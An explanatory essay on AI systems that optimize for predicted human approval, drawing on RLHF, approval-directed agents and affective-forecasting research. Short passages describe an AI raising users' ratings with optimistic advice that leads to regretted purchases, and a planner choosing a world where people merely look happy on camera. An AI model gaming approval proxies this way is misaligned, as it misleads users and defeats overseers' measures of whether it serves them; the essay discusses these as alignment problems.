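# Can AI systems optimize for predicted human approval of unprecedented outcomes?

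## What optimizing for predicted approval means

Optimizing for predicted approval means estimating how much people would approve of each of several possible results and pursuing the one with the highest estimate. An AI system that does this needs to forecast human judgment, but it doesn't need a theory of what makes a result good. For results people have experienced, the forecast can draw on what they have said about them. If nobody has experienced a result, the forecast rests on people's guesses about how they would react.

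Suppose a town with long winters has enough money for one large project, and an AI system ranks three possible futures for the town by the share of residents it expects to approve of each. The town could build a ring road, close its center to cars, or put a transparent roof over everything, including streets and gardens, and keep the air at 20 degrees Celsius all year. Many towns have ring roads or car-free centers, but no town has had a roof like this.

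Researchers have built similar systems. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had language models stand in for the communities of Chicago and Houston and vote on transit policies. Each policy set a bus fare, a sales tax and a fee on drivers at a low, medium or high level, which makes 27 policies in all. A conventional travel model first estimated how each policy would affect travel times, costs and congestion, and the simulated residents were shown such estimates when they voted. Venture-funded firms also sell "synthetic audiences" that predict how a public might react to a proposal, according to *Beyond the Townhall* (2026). These systems are attractive because surveys are slow and expensive, and rarely cover the exact group and the exact change at hand. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) makes this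 point, as does most work in this area. The roof is a harder case than fares, taxes and metro closures because it is unfamiliar.

### Three judgments that can disagree

Suppose the town surveys its residents in January. Their answers are *stated approval*, the judgment a person gives of an outcome before it happens. If the town goes ahead and repeats the survey after five years, the new answers are *later approval*, the judgment a person gives after living with the outcome. *Considered approval* is the judgment a person would give with full information and time to reflect. The figures below are invented but plausible.

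| Future | Stated approval | Later approval | Considered approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| Car-free center | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Roof over the town | 65% | 45% | 35% |

Residents surveyed in January approve most of the roof, because they picture warm streets and no snow to shovel. Five years later, the car-free center would have the highest approval, because drivers would be used to walking and the shopkeepers who lost trade would have moved away and stopped answering surveys. People living under the roof would miss the weather by then. A resident who knew all of this beforehand and had time to weigh the shopkeepers' losses against everyone else's gains might narrowly prefer the ring road.

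*Predicted approval* is a system's estimate of one of these judgments, and which one it estimates can determine what it does. With the figures above, even a system that predicts perfectly would build the roof, close the center or build the ring road depending on which column it predicts. Which column should count is as much a moral question as a technical one.

The columns also differ in what data exist. The town can collect stated approval for all three futures this month. Other towns can supply later approval for ring roads and car-free centers, but nobody can supply it for the roof until somebody builds one. Considered approval leaves no record at all, since no one ever has full information. So a system meant to predict later approval of the roof will probably have to learn from stated approval, and its total error then has two parts. Write M for the system's estimate, S for stated approval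 and L for later approval:

M − L = (M − S) + (S − L)

The first bracket is the system's error in predicting what residents say, and the second is the residents' error in predicting what they will say later. If the system predicts 68% approval of the roof, it is 23 points too high. Of those, 3 points come from the system's error and 20 from the residents'. A better model of the survey could remove the 3 points, but the other 20 would remain.

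### Approval, happiness and welfare

None of the three columns measures how happy the residents are or how well their lives go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), philosophers use "happiness" to mean either a state of mind or a life that goes well for the person who leads it. Below, "happiness" means the state of mind, and "welfare" or "well-being" means a life that goes well for the person who leads it.

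People's approval of their lives can differ from both how they feel and how well off they are. The encyclopedia's happiness entry describes a suffering artist who wholeheartedly affirms her life although she feels wretched for much of it. It also describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he has come to prize fortitude and gratitude, but still believes he is worse off. Approval of a town's future can differ even more from a person's own feelings and well-being, because it need not concern that person's life. A retired resident may approve of the car-free center for the sake of the neighborhood's children, even though she dislikes the longer walk it gives her to the pharmacy.

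How much approval reveals about welfare depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the usual theories into three families. For a hedonist, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so approval is at most evidence of it. For an objective-list theorist, things such as knowledge or friendship benefit people whether or not they want them, so a whole town could approve of a future that is bad for it. Desire theories, which say that welfare is getting what one wants, connect it most closely to approval, but they have difficulty with people who do not know their options. A young orphan raised in a monastery may be free to stay as a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives, and it seems quite possible that he would have been better off leaving.

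Desire theorists answer by counting what a person would want if fully informed, rather than what they actually want. On this informed-desire account, the best life for a person is the one they would want if they knew all the non-evaluative facts, meaning facts about what the options are like and not about which is better. Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's criticism of such accounts, frames the test as what a person's fully informed self, an "Ideal Advisor", would have that person pursue. Considered approval applies the same test to any outcome, including a town's future, so it raises the same doubts. In a well-known example from John Rawls, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her, while others take the case to show that full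 information does not guarantee a good choice.

### How ratings become a training target

The most familiar way to optimize an AI system for human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use with other methods to turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Next, people compare answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single score. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

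The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons. If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of them, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The calculation uses only those choices, not the reasons behind them, so picking an answer because it is well reasoned affects the scores in the same way as picking it because it sounds well reasoned. Lambert therefore calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

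Some ratings are close to direct reports, such as a rating of a joke the person has already heard. But the value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks a chatbot which product to buy. The shopper rates the conversation before the product arrives, and may be delighted with optimistic advice that leads to a purchase they regret. The rating is therefore an implicit forecast of how the purchase will turn out.

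Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the sum of what they gain and lose over the period after the conversation, with later gains and losses counting for less. The *foresight value* of the conversation is the expected utility if the world is as the person believes it to be when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is the expected utility under a model of the world that doesn't depend on that belief. Liang and colleagues use the AI system's own model of the world, kept separate from whatever the system told the user. Because the system's advice shapes the person's belief, it can raise the foresight value while the utility stays the same or falls. *Foresight feedback* is a rating that someone gives before the consequences are known, so it is a form of stated approval. *Hindsight feedback* comes after the consequences, and it is later approval if they are real rather than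 simulated.

### Approving an action and approving an outcome

RLHF uses past ratings to shape a chatbot's behavior. A system could also predict approval each time it makes a decision. *Approval directed agents*, an Arbital essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines such a system, known as an *approval-directed agent*. In the essay, an agent named Arthur estimates the rating its human overseer, Hugh, would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

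Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so Christiano can imagine him spending long hours on every small decision, with powerful computers, assistants and even the benefit of hindsight. In the terms used for the town, Arthur predicts something like considered approval. But more thinking is not necessarily safer, because someone who reflected for a very long time might stop caring much about the real world or become convinced of living in a simulation. Christiano is more comfortable with what a person would say after a few hours at a desk.

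Arthur's ratings apply to actions, while the town's residents judge outcomes. Christiano thinks this narrower target has advantages, including that mistakes should be easier to notice and correct. But consequences still matter, because Christiano says Hugh should rate one action above another if Hugh expects it to have better consequences. To rate the action "start building the roof", Hugh has to form a view of what life under the roof would be like, which puts him in the same position as everyone who answered the January survey.

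### New to whom?

A resident who has never lived with a car-free center can ask a cousin two towns over what it is like. The roof is new to everyone, which makes it an *unprecedented outcome*. People can also fail to predict whether they will approve of a common outcome. Billions of people have become parents, but having a child can change what people care about, so they may judge parenthood by different priorities afterwards than they did in advance.

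The philosopher L. A. Paul has named two of these ideas, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. An *epistemic transformation* teaches a person something they could not have imagined without the experience, such as the taste of durian. A *personal transformation* changes the person's core preferences, values or goals. Paul reserves "transformative experience" for cases that do both. Both terms apply whether or not anyone else has had the experience, a distinction that matters a good deal to a forecaster.

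Precedent matters because other people's reports help predict how someone will judge an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example in which half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous. Someone expecting a child could then put her own chance of doing so at one half, unless she had reason to think she belonged to a group with a different rate. There is no such rate for living in a roofed town. A forecaster can still reason from similar experiences, as a person who knows green and red grapes can guess what a yellow one is like, and residents do know shopping malls and greenhouses. It is uncertain how much those experiences reveal about living under a roofed town for decades, because nobody lives in a mall or greenhouse that long.

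An outcome can also be novel in more than one of these ways. A flavor of ice cream that no one has tasted is unprecedented but won't change anyone's values, while the roof might well change the values of the people in the town. Children who grow up under it will judge it by tastes they formed there, and some of them may find rain disgusting.

### Two ways to be wrong about the future

A forecast of approval has to predict both what will happen and how people will react to it. Most research on prediction used to deal with external events, such as a share price, or with people's own behavior. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, argue that this left out how people will feel, which is what they mostly want to know. *Affective forecasting* is the prediction of one's own future feelings, including whether they will be good or bad, which emotions they will be, how strong they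 will be, and how long they will last.

A *factual error* is a mistake about what will happen. *Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2012) describes someone who wants to skip a party because they imagine classical music and seaweed crackers. Their spouse drags them along, the party turns out to have cheap beer and hula hoops, and they have a marvelous time. They knew their own tastes but were wrong about what the party would be like.

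An *evaluative error* is a mistake about how one will feel about or judge what happens. For example, a student might learn everything about the hours, pay and work of a tax attorney, take the job, and find it all as described. The student still makes an evaluative error if they expected the job to satisfy them for decades and the satisfaction fades within a year.

These two errors call for different remedies. A better engineering report can correct residents who think the roof will never leak, but it does little for those who know exactly how the roof will perform and are wrong about whether they will like living under it. A person can also predict a feeling correctly and still misjudge whether they will endorse the life that comes with it, so evidence about forecasts of feelings bears only partly on forecasts of approval.

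### Where error can enter

Errors can enter at four points between the January survey and the verdict on a finished roof. The residents make the initial forecast, and they may be wrong about the roof or about themselves.

Then a model learns from their answers. It may misinterpret them, or extend them to a future that none of them was about. It may also learn to predict the record of a judgment instead of the judgment itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that always picks the action predicted to lead to the most happy humans, but whose predictions cover only what cameras will show. Such a planner could easily choose a world where people merely look happy on camera. In the town's case, the equivalent would be a future that merely scores well on the survey form.

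The system then chooses the future with the highest estimate. An estimate can be the highest because the future is good or because the system overestimated it, and comparing the estimates isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Finally, the residents live under the roof and say what they think of it. By then they may have forgotten what winter was like, or come to approve of whatever they are used to. If so, a system that treats their judgment as the truth will also learn the effects of forgetting or habit.

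## How people forecast their reactions and where they err

To answer the January survey, a resident has to do something like picture life under the roof, notice how the picture makes her feel, and then adjust for whatever it leaves out, such as the years that will pass before anyone asks her again. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, describe the same sequence in people predicting how they would feel a week after losing a job. They first imagine getting the news, then adjust for the week that will have passed. People tend to adjust too little, and because most feelings are strongest at the start, their forecasts come out too extreme.

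Any of these steps can go wrong. The picture may not match the event, as with the party that turned out to have hula hoops. The feeling the picture produces depends on the mood and tastes of the person imagining it. The adjustment can leave out whatever else is happening in the person's life, or how people make peace with what happens to them. Familiarity doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes, because people also forecast from theories about how things feel, and their memories may be too distorted to correct the theories. Gilbert and colleagues cite research in which North Americans greatly overestimated how much distress women feel before menstruation, even though menstruation is a common experience.

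People are seldom wrong about whether an event will feel good or bad. They know, for example, that a holiday will be nicer than surgery. They typically err by overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings, a tendency called the *impact bias*.

### Thinking about one thing at a time

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated the life of a student with their own values and interests at one of the other universities. Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied, with a gap of 0.01 points after adjustment for demographic differences. But Midwestern students expected a gap of 0.57 points in California's favor, and Californian students expected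 one of 0.64.

The students were roughly right about the weather. Californians liked their winters better by about 4 points, and students who imagined the other region predicted a difference of between 3 and 4.4. But they wrongly assumed that a pleasant winter would make life as a whole more satisfying. Psychologists call this error *focalism*. People overestimate how much they will think about one thing and underestimate how much everything else will occupy them. Students in Los Angeles, like students in Ohio, spend most of the day occupied with coursework, money and friends.

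None of these students moved, so the study doesn't show how a Midwesterner would feel after a year in Los Angeles. It compares residents with outsiders' guesses about residents. It is still unusually close to the town's problem, since the roof would mainly change the climate. Schkade and Kahneman originally asked how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations.

A housing lottery is a cleaner test because chance decides who lives where. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) asked students how happy they would be a year after a random draw placed them in a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. Wilson and Gilbert report that the students expected a large difference on a 7-point scale, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) puts the overestimate at about one standard deviation in each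 of the 2003 paper's two studies. According to a 2022 review by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organization, the students based their forecasts mostly on the buildings because the buildings differed a lot and the social life in them differed little. When asked directly, the students said that social life mattered more.

This is a problem for any survey that presents options side by side, as the town's does, because comparing options draws attention to their differences, whether or not they matter much.

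Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can check each person's forecast against that person's later report. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) compared home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with their actual satisfaction at that point. The sample was 800 German adults, according to OrthoAtlanta's news item *Happiness From Home Buying Is Often Fleeting, Study Shows*. Moving into a purchased home was associated with higher life satisfaction, but buyers overestimated the long-term gain. The published version's abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, links this error to people who moved mainly in order to buy. However, the buyers were not randomly assigned their homes, and they may have been optimistic about the next five years for other reasons too.

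A fairly simple exercise reduces focalism but doesn't eliminate it. Football fans predict less extreme reactions to their team's next win or loss if they first think through what else they will be doing that week. The exercise depends on people knowing roughly what their week will look like, as football fans do.

### Neglecting the ability to cope

Gilbert and colleagues studied tenure decisions, in which a university either gives an assistant professor something close to a job for life or sends the person away. They wrote to current assistant professors at the University of Texas and to former ones whose cases the university had decided in the previous ten years. The current professors predicted how happy they would be at various times after either decision, and the former ones reported how happy they were. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

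| | Forecast if granted | Forecast if denied | Report after grant | Report after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 3.42 | 5.24 | 4.71 |
| Years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 4.97 | 5.82 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, the forecasters expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points, but the reported difference between the two groups of former professors was about 0.5. For the next five years, the expected difference was 0.7 and the reported one 0.6. So the forecasters understood that the disappointment would fade, and their main mistake was expecting it to take longer than it did.

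This famous study was small. Only 33 current professors replied, about a third of those who received the questionnaire, and the figure of 4.71 comes from seven people. The forecasters and the former professors were also different people. The small gap between former professors who got tenure and those who didn't was not statistically significant, but a sample this small is weak evidence that tenure makes no difference.

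Focalism should make people overestimate their reactions to good and bad events alike. Gilbert and colleagues proposed another cause that applies only to bad events. People explain away failures, find fault with what they have lost and discover advantages in what they have left. They do this mostly without noticing, so they don't account for it when they forecast how they will feel. Gilbert and colleagues call this oversight *immune neglect*, likening people's capacity to cope to the body's immune system.

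Their survey of students' love lives fits this account. Students who had never been through a breakup expected their happiness to be 3.89 out of 7 two months after one, but students who had broken up within the past two months reported 5.42. Single students expected their happiness to be 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships reported between 5.7 and 5.9. Students therefore badly underestimated how happy they would be after a breakup but accurately predicted how happy they would be in a relationship. However, some of the 36 students with recent breakups had presumably wanted them, which complicates the comparison.

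Laboratory experiments can keep an event the same while varying how easy it is to cope with. In one, people were turned down for a desirable job. Ten minutes later, those rejected by a single capricious interviewer were less upset than those rejected by a panel, presumably because one person's opinion is easier to dismiss. People who predicted their reactions did not foresee this difference.

People make similar errors about illness. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which people on kidney dialysis rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. Both groups overestimated the difference. The healthy people thought they would be at −0.4 on dialysis, and the patients thought they would be at 1.2 if they were healthy. In a related study, transplant patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 in the year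 after the operation, but afterwards they put the improvement at 15.

### Projecting present tastes

A person who shops for groceries right after lunch tends to underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. This is *projection bias*, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) expressed it in a formula:

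predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

"Utility" here is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, and the "state" is whatever their tastes depend on, such as hunger, habit or mood. The two terms on the right are the value of the same outcome to the person as they will be and as they are now. The forecast is perfect if α is 0, while an α of 1 means the person assumes their tastes won't change at all.

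Take a resident who drives everywhere. With her present habits, a car-free center would be worth −10 to her. After a few years of walking she would value it at +5. If α is 0.4, she predicts

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = 3 − 4 = −1

and votes against something she would have welcomed. With these values her forecast is negative whenever α is above one third, so a moderate bias is enough to reverse her vote.

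The same arithmetic can make people accept something they will dislike. Suppose that someone who has just shoveled snow in January values the roof at +10, but will value it at −4 after living without weather for some years. With α at 0.4, their January forecast is −2.4 + 4 = +1.6, though it might be different in July.

Anyone who knew α could recover the true value from a biased forecast. In the driver's case, (−1 + 4) / 0.6 = +5. But α is an average that researchers estimate from choices whose results they can observe. It may differ between people and between outcomes, and nobody can check it for the roof.

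Projection bias explains some cases in which people underestimate their future reactions. In one of Wilson and Gilbert's examples, people addicted to heroin who have just injected it underestimate how much they will crave it later. People can also underestimate their reactions because the real event includes things they didn't imagine. According to *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019), this happens with unforeseen physical cues, such as the smell of baking cookies.

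People also mispredict how much they will enjoy talking to strangers. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder (2014) told some commuters to talk to a stranger on the way to work and others to sit alone. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, but other commuters had predicted the opposite. Lench and colleagues cite related research suggesting that people have to present themselves in a good light when they talk to a stranger, and that forecasters overlook how good this feels.

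So exaggeration is common but not universal, and no single correction, such as scaling every forecast down by a third, would repair them all.

### Did researchers ask a misleading question?

In 2012, Levine and colleagues argued that part of the impact bias came from the way psychologists had measured it. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and say how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Later they ask how happy people feel in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined an election victory may reasonably take the first question to mean "how happy will you be about the election?" Their answer can then look like an exaggeration even though they understood their own feelings.

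To test this, Levine and colleagues questioned students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and again one to three days after it. The wording of the question made no difference to the students' predictions before the election. Obama's supporters predicted a happiness of 7.43 out of 9 when asked about their feelings in general and 7.50 when asked about his victory. After the election, the wording made a large difference to the feelings students reported. When asked about their feelings in general, supporters of both candidates reported weaker reactions than they had predicted. When asked about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than predicted.

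In a separate study, at least 75% of the people who answered the general question said they had understood it to be about the election. Levine and colleagues then tried to fix the misunderstanding in a study of exam grades. Some students first answered questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made the meaning of the general question clear. Among students who did worse than they had expected, the average error fell from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a 9-point scale.

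Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. They measured the exaggeration in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Question about actual feelings | Right after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| About feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| About the event itself | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the general question after a delay showed a reliable bias, and most studies had used exactly that combination.

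Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, rejected nearly all of this. They objected that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted them, used a faulty classification, included experiments designed to shrink the bias, and coded some results in the wrong direction. With their corrections, the −0.01 became 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies, and the 0.37 became 0.53. They also thought focalism could explain the new experiments. Expecting a strong reaction may have made people more inclined to read the question as being about the event, and the extra questions about the exam may have made students think about the rest of their lives.

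Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They pointed out that the delayed general question still produced the largest bias under Wilson and Gilbert's own coding. They also went back to their data and found that students who made more extreme forecasts, or who cared more about the election, were no more likely to misread the question. Students who had answered the clarifying questions did not expect to think about their grade any less than the others did.

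Part of the dispute was about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call two minutes a delay, since people would obviously still be thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues responded with an experiment that gave evidence that feelings can fade a good deal in two minutes. People read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted that the full article would make them feel bad at 4.92 out of 9. Readers who rated their feelings immediately after the full article gave 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first watched a neutral two-minute video gave 2.93.

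The experiments are more conclusive than the averages. The 0.37 and the −0.01 each come from a different set of seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change either figure substantially. The experiments hold the event constant and change only the question, and they are strong evidence that the usual question inflated the bias. They don't eliminate the bias, and Levine and colleagues never said they did. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood.

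Lench and colleagues (2019) then measured the parts separately. They followed 643 students through a midterm exam and 706 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. Participants predicted how intensely they would feel about the result, how often they would feel that way, and how it would affect their mood. Compared with how they felt two days after learning their grades, the students had overestimated intensity by 0.36 points on a 9-point scale, frequency by 1.16 and the effect on mood by 0.55. For the election, the error in intensity was almost zero, while the errors in frequency and mood were 1.37 and 1.25 on an 11-point scale. The error about mood also grew with time, from 0.84 a few days after the election to 1.76 three weeks later.

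On this evidence, a resident may predict quite well how she will feel about the roof when she thinks about it, but she will be worse at predicting how often she will think about it and how much it will affect an ordinary day.

### Wrong about the size, right about the order

Choosing well among possible futures depends more on ranking them correctly than on predicting exactly how satisfying each would be. If residents predict satisfaction of 9, 6 and 3 for three futures, and later report 6, 5.5 and 5, they still chose correctly because the order was right, even though every forecast was wrong. Psychologists call predicting the level of a future feeling *absolute accuracy*, and predicting which events will feel better than others *relative accuracy*. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalyzed past studies and found that people's forecasts had poor absolute accuracy but much better relative accuracy.

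Levine and colleagues note that the average correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.28 across 16 studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's forecasts therefore contain real information, but not much. Such a correlation also usually compares different people who face the same event, so it shows whether those who expect to be happier than others end up happier than others. To choose between a roof and a ring road, the town needs to know whether the same person can predict which of two events they would feel better about.

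In the first study of *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 Australian adults predicted every evening for a week how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. During the day, they received nine phone prompts to report how they felt at that moment. On average, they overestimated positive feelings by 3 points and negative ones by 6. Their forecasts for the whole week were worse, overestimating negative feelings by 16 points.

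People could also tell better days from worse ones in their forecasts, but they overestimated the difference. When someone predicted a day 10 points more positive than their usual forecast, it turned out, on average, about 2.6 points more positive than their usual day.

In the second study, 69 Stanford University students and alumni named the thing they were least looking forward to each morning for two weeks and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening, they reported how it had made them feel. They predicted slightly more negative feeling than they reported, by 0.16 on a 5-point scale, and slightly less positive feeling, by 0.15. Relative accuracy was higher here. For each extra point of negative feeling they predicted, people reported about half a point more, and for each extra point of positive feeling, about 0.6 more. The sample was small, and people gave their evening ratings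 just after saying whether the event had gone as expected, which could have influenced the ratings.

The results also depended on when people reported their feelings. In the first study, the overestimate of negative feelings disappeared when Moeck and colleagues compared forecasts with people's evening summaries instead of their ratings during the day. Forecasts and summaries both depend on memory, which may be why they agree. Later approval is also a summary from memory, so a resident's forecast might match what she says about the roof after five years better than it matches how she felt during them.

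These results are encouraging for ranking outcomes by forecast, with two reservations. First, the events were the ordinary events of a week, which people had experienced many times before. Second, people can forecast relative reactions well on average and still make predictable mistakes about particular pairs. Students expected to be happier in the better dormitory but were about equally happy in either, and commuters ranked their two options in the wrong order.

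People can also rank outcomes in the wrong order because they overlook how they will cope with them. They prefer to buy clothes from a shop that accepts returns, but according to Wilson and Gilbert they are often happier with clothes they can't return, because they then make an effort to like them. People also expect an insult from a close friend to hurt for longer than one from a stranger, yet they may recover from it faster because they have more reason to come to terms with it. Measuring such forecasts more accurately won't correct a ranking based on them.

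### From feelings to approval

Almost all of this research is about happiness, mood or life satisfaction, and some findings apply to approval better than others.

There is some reason to expect people to forecast their approval more accurately than their mood. The question "do you approve of the roof?" names the roof, both before the town builds it and five years later. In that respect it is closer to the question about Obama's victory, which people answered accurately, than to the question about happiness in general, which they did not. In the election study, the correlation between predicted and later feelings about the victory was 0.89, though much of that probably reflects people knowing which party they supported. The corresponding correlation in the exam study was 0.31.

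That accuracy has a drawback, because a question that names the roof makes people think about the roof, while most of life under it would consist of other things. The Californian students could have approved of their climate every time someone asked and still been no more satisfied with their lives than students in Michigan. A system that predicted such answers perfectly could spend the town's money on something people endorse when asked and otherwise hardly notice. That is a mistake if approval is meant to indicate well-being, but residents' mood on an average day matters less if they are judging what kind of town they want to have.

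Coping affects approval as well as mood. After a breakup, for example, people come to judge a former partner as less suitable than they did before. Someone who overlooks coping when predicting her mood will probably also overlook it when predicting what she will approve of. She may say in January that she could never accept losing the snow, and five years later say that snow was mostly a nuisance.

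Approval also depends on values, which people may not expect to change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some described how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change over the coming decade than people ten years older remembered over the last one. People also offered an average of $129 to see the band they liked now in ten years' time, but $80 to see the band they had liked ten years ago perform today.

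If people assume their present values won't change, the projection formula also applies to approval, with values in place of tastes. A resident then judges the roof partly by standards she will no longer hold when she lives under it.

The first of two serious objections to the study is that it relies on memory. The 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed, in which case the 30-year-olds' predictions could be right. People do misremember in this way. In the transplant study that the Happier Lives Institute describes, patients later recalled their quality of life before the operation as much lower than they had rated it at the time. Quoidbach and his coauthors compared remembered change with a survey that had tested the same people about ten years apart, and the two agreed, but the comparison covered personality, not values.

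The other objection is statistical, and it holds even if everyone's memory is perfect. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 6 out of 10. She is sure her rating will change, but it is equally likely to fall to 4 or rise to 8. Her best single prediction is 6, which a researcher would record as a prediction of no change. Ten years later, her rating will have moved 2 points in either case. A population of such people would seem to believe that their values were final, although every one of them expected to change. The same problem affects the concert prices, since a person who has no idea which band she will like in ten years might sensibly bid for the one she likes now.

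It makes little difference to a forecast of approval whether people wrongly expect their values to stay the same or can't say how they will change, because in both cases the January answer is based on their present values. The study measured only the change that comes with ten ordinary years. It did not test whether people can foresee how an outcome such as the roof would itself change what they value.

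## Whether forecasts get worse when the outcome is new

The people in these studies were mostly forecasting things they already knew something about, such as an exam, an election or next week's moods. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people have no basis for forecasting some experiences. If she is right and the roof is such an experience, the January survey would be very weak evidence of whether residents will later approve of it, even if they can judge a new bus route well.

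### Paul's argument

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the book's first chapter, Paul imagines a one-time offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say they love it but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks you shouldn't rely on their enthusiasm alone, because you can't picture the life they describe and they now judge it by a vampire's preferences. She sees the same structure in real choices. For example, a man who has been deaf from birth and has built his life around the Deaf community may be considering a cochlear implant that would let him hear.

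The argument starts from a standard rule for rational choice, which Villiger (2024), in a review article also called *Transformative Experience*, sets out step by step. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value of an option = Σ P(outcome) × V(outcome)

The sum covers every outcome the option might lead to, where P is the outcome's probability and V is its value to the person choosing. Paul holds that part of V, which she calls *subjective value*, comes from what the outcome would be like to live through, and that people have to work this out by imagining themselves in it. She thinks they can't do that for a kind of experience they have never had. V is then unknown for that outcome, so they can't complete the sum or compare the option with any other. Knowing the rest of V doesn't help, because the missing part could be good or bad enough to outweigh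 it. If the experience also changes what people value, they have to decide whether to use their present preferences or their future ones, which they don't know.

Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, good or bad. Villiger reports that few philosophers accept this. If an unknown experience can outweigh everything else, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. The solution would also make surveys harder to interpret, because if a resident votes for the roof out of curiosity, we learn little about whether she will approve of it in five years.

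Other critics reply that people know more about new experiences than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining having a child. Paul replies to Harman that parenthood may not be transformative for someone with that much relevant experience. This keeps Paul's definition of a transformative experience intact, but makes it hard to tell in advance which outcomes the argument covers. The roof seems closer to parenthood than to gaining a new sense, because residents at least know what malls and greenhouses are like.

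Part of Paul's argument doesn't apply to AI systems. She wants people to make such choices authentically, which for her means imagining the outcome from their own point of view. According to Villiger, even someone who somehow knew an outcome's subjective value without imagining it would not be choosing authentically in Paul's sense. A system that predicts approval only has to predict what people will say, and it can use any method that works. The relevant question for such a system is whether people's forecasts are less accurate when an experience is transformative, which researchers can test.

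### A test with four studies

Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested whether forecasts get worse when the outcome is new, using the 84 studies in Levine and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis. They sorted the studies by the event people had forecast, separating events that were both epistemically and personally transformative, such as a serious disease, from events that were neither, such as a football game. They kept 48 studies after excluding those that asked about particular emotions instead of happiness in general (about 30% of the total) and those whose result combined more than one type of event.

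| | Studies | Participants | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative events | 4 | 926 | 0.706 |
| Other events | 44 | 4,104 | 0.697 |

The errors are sizes in standard deviations, regardless of whether a study found overestimation or underestimation, and larger studies count for more in the averages. The two averages are almost identical, and their difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49).

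Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Nobody had established that threshold for affective forecasting, so they used 0.24, the smallest effect they could find that psychologists treated as clinically relevant. The test ruled out anything larger. They concluded that the transformative nature of an experience is not what makes it hard to forecast, and that Paul's main argument is therefore mistaken if they measured the right things.

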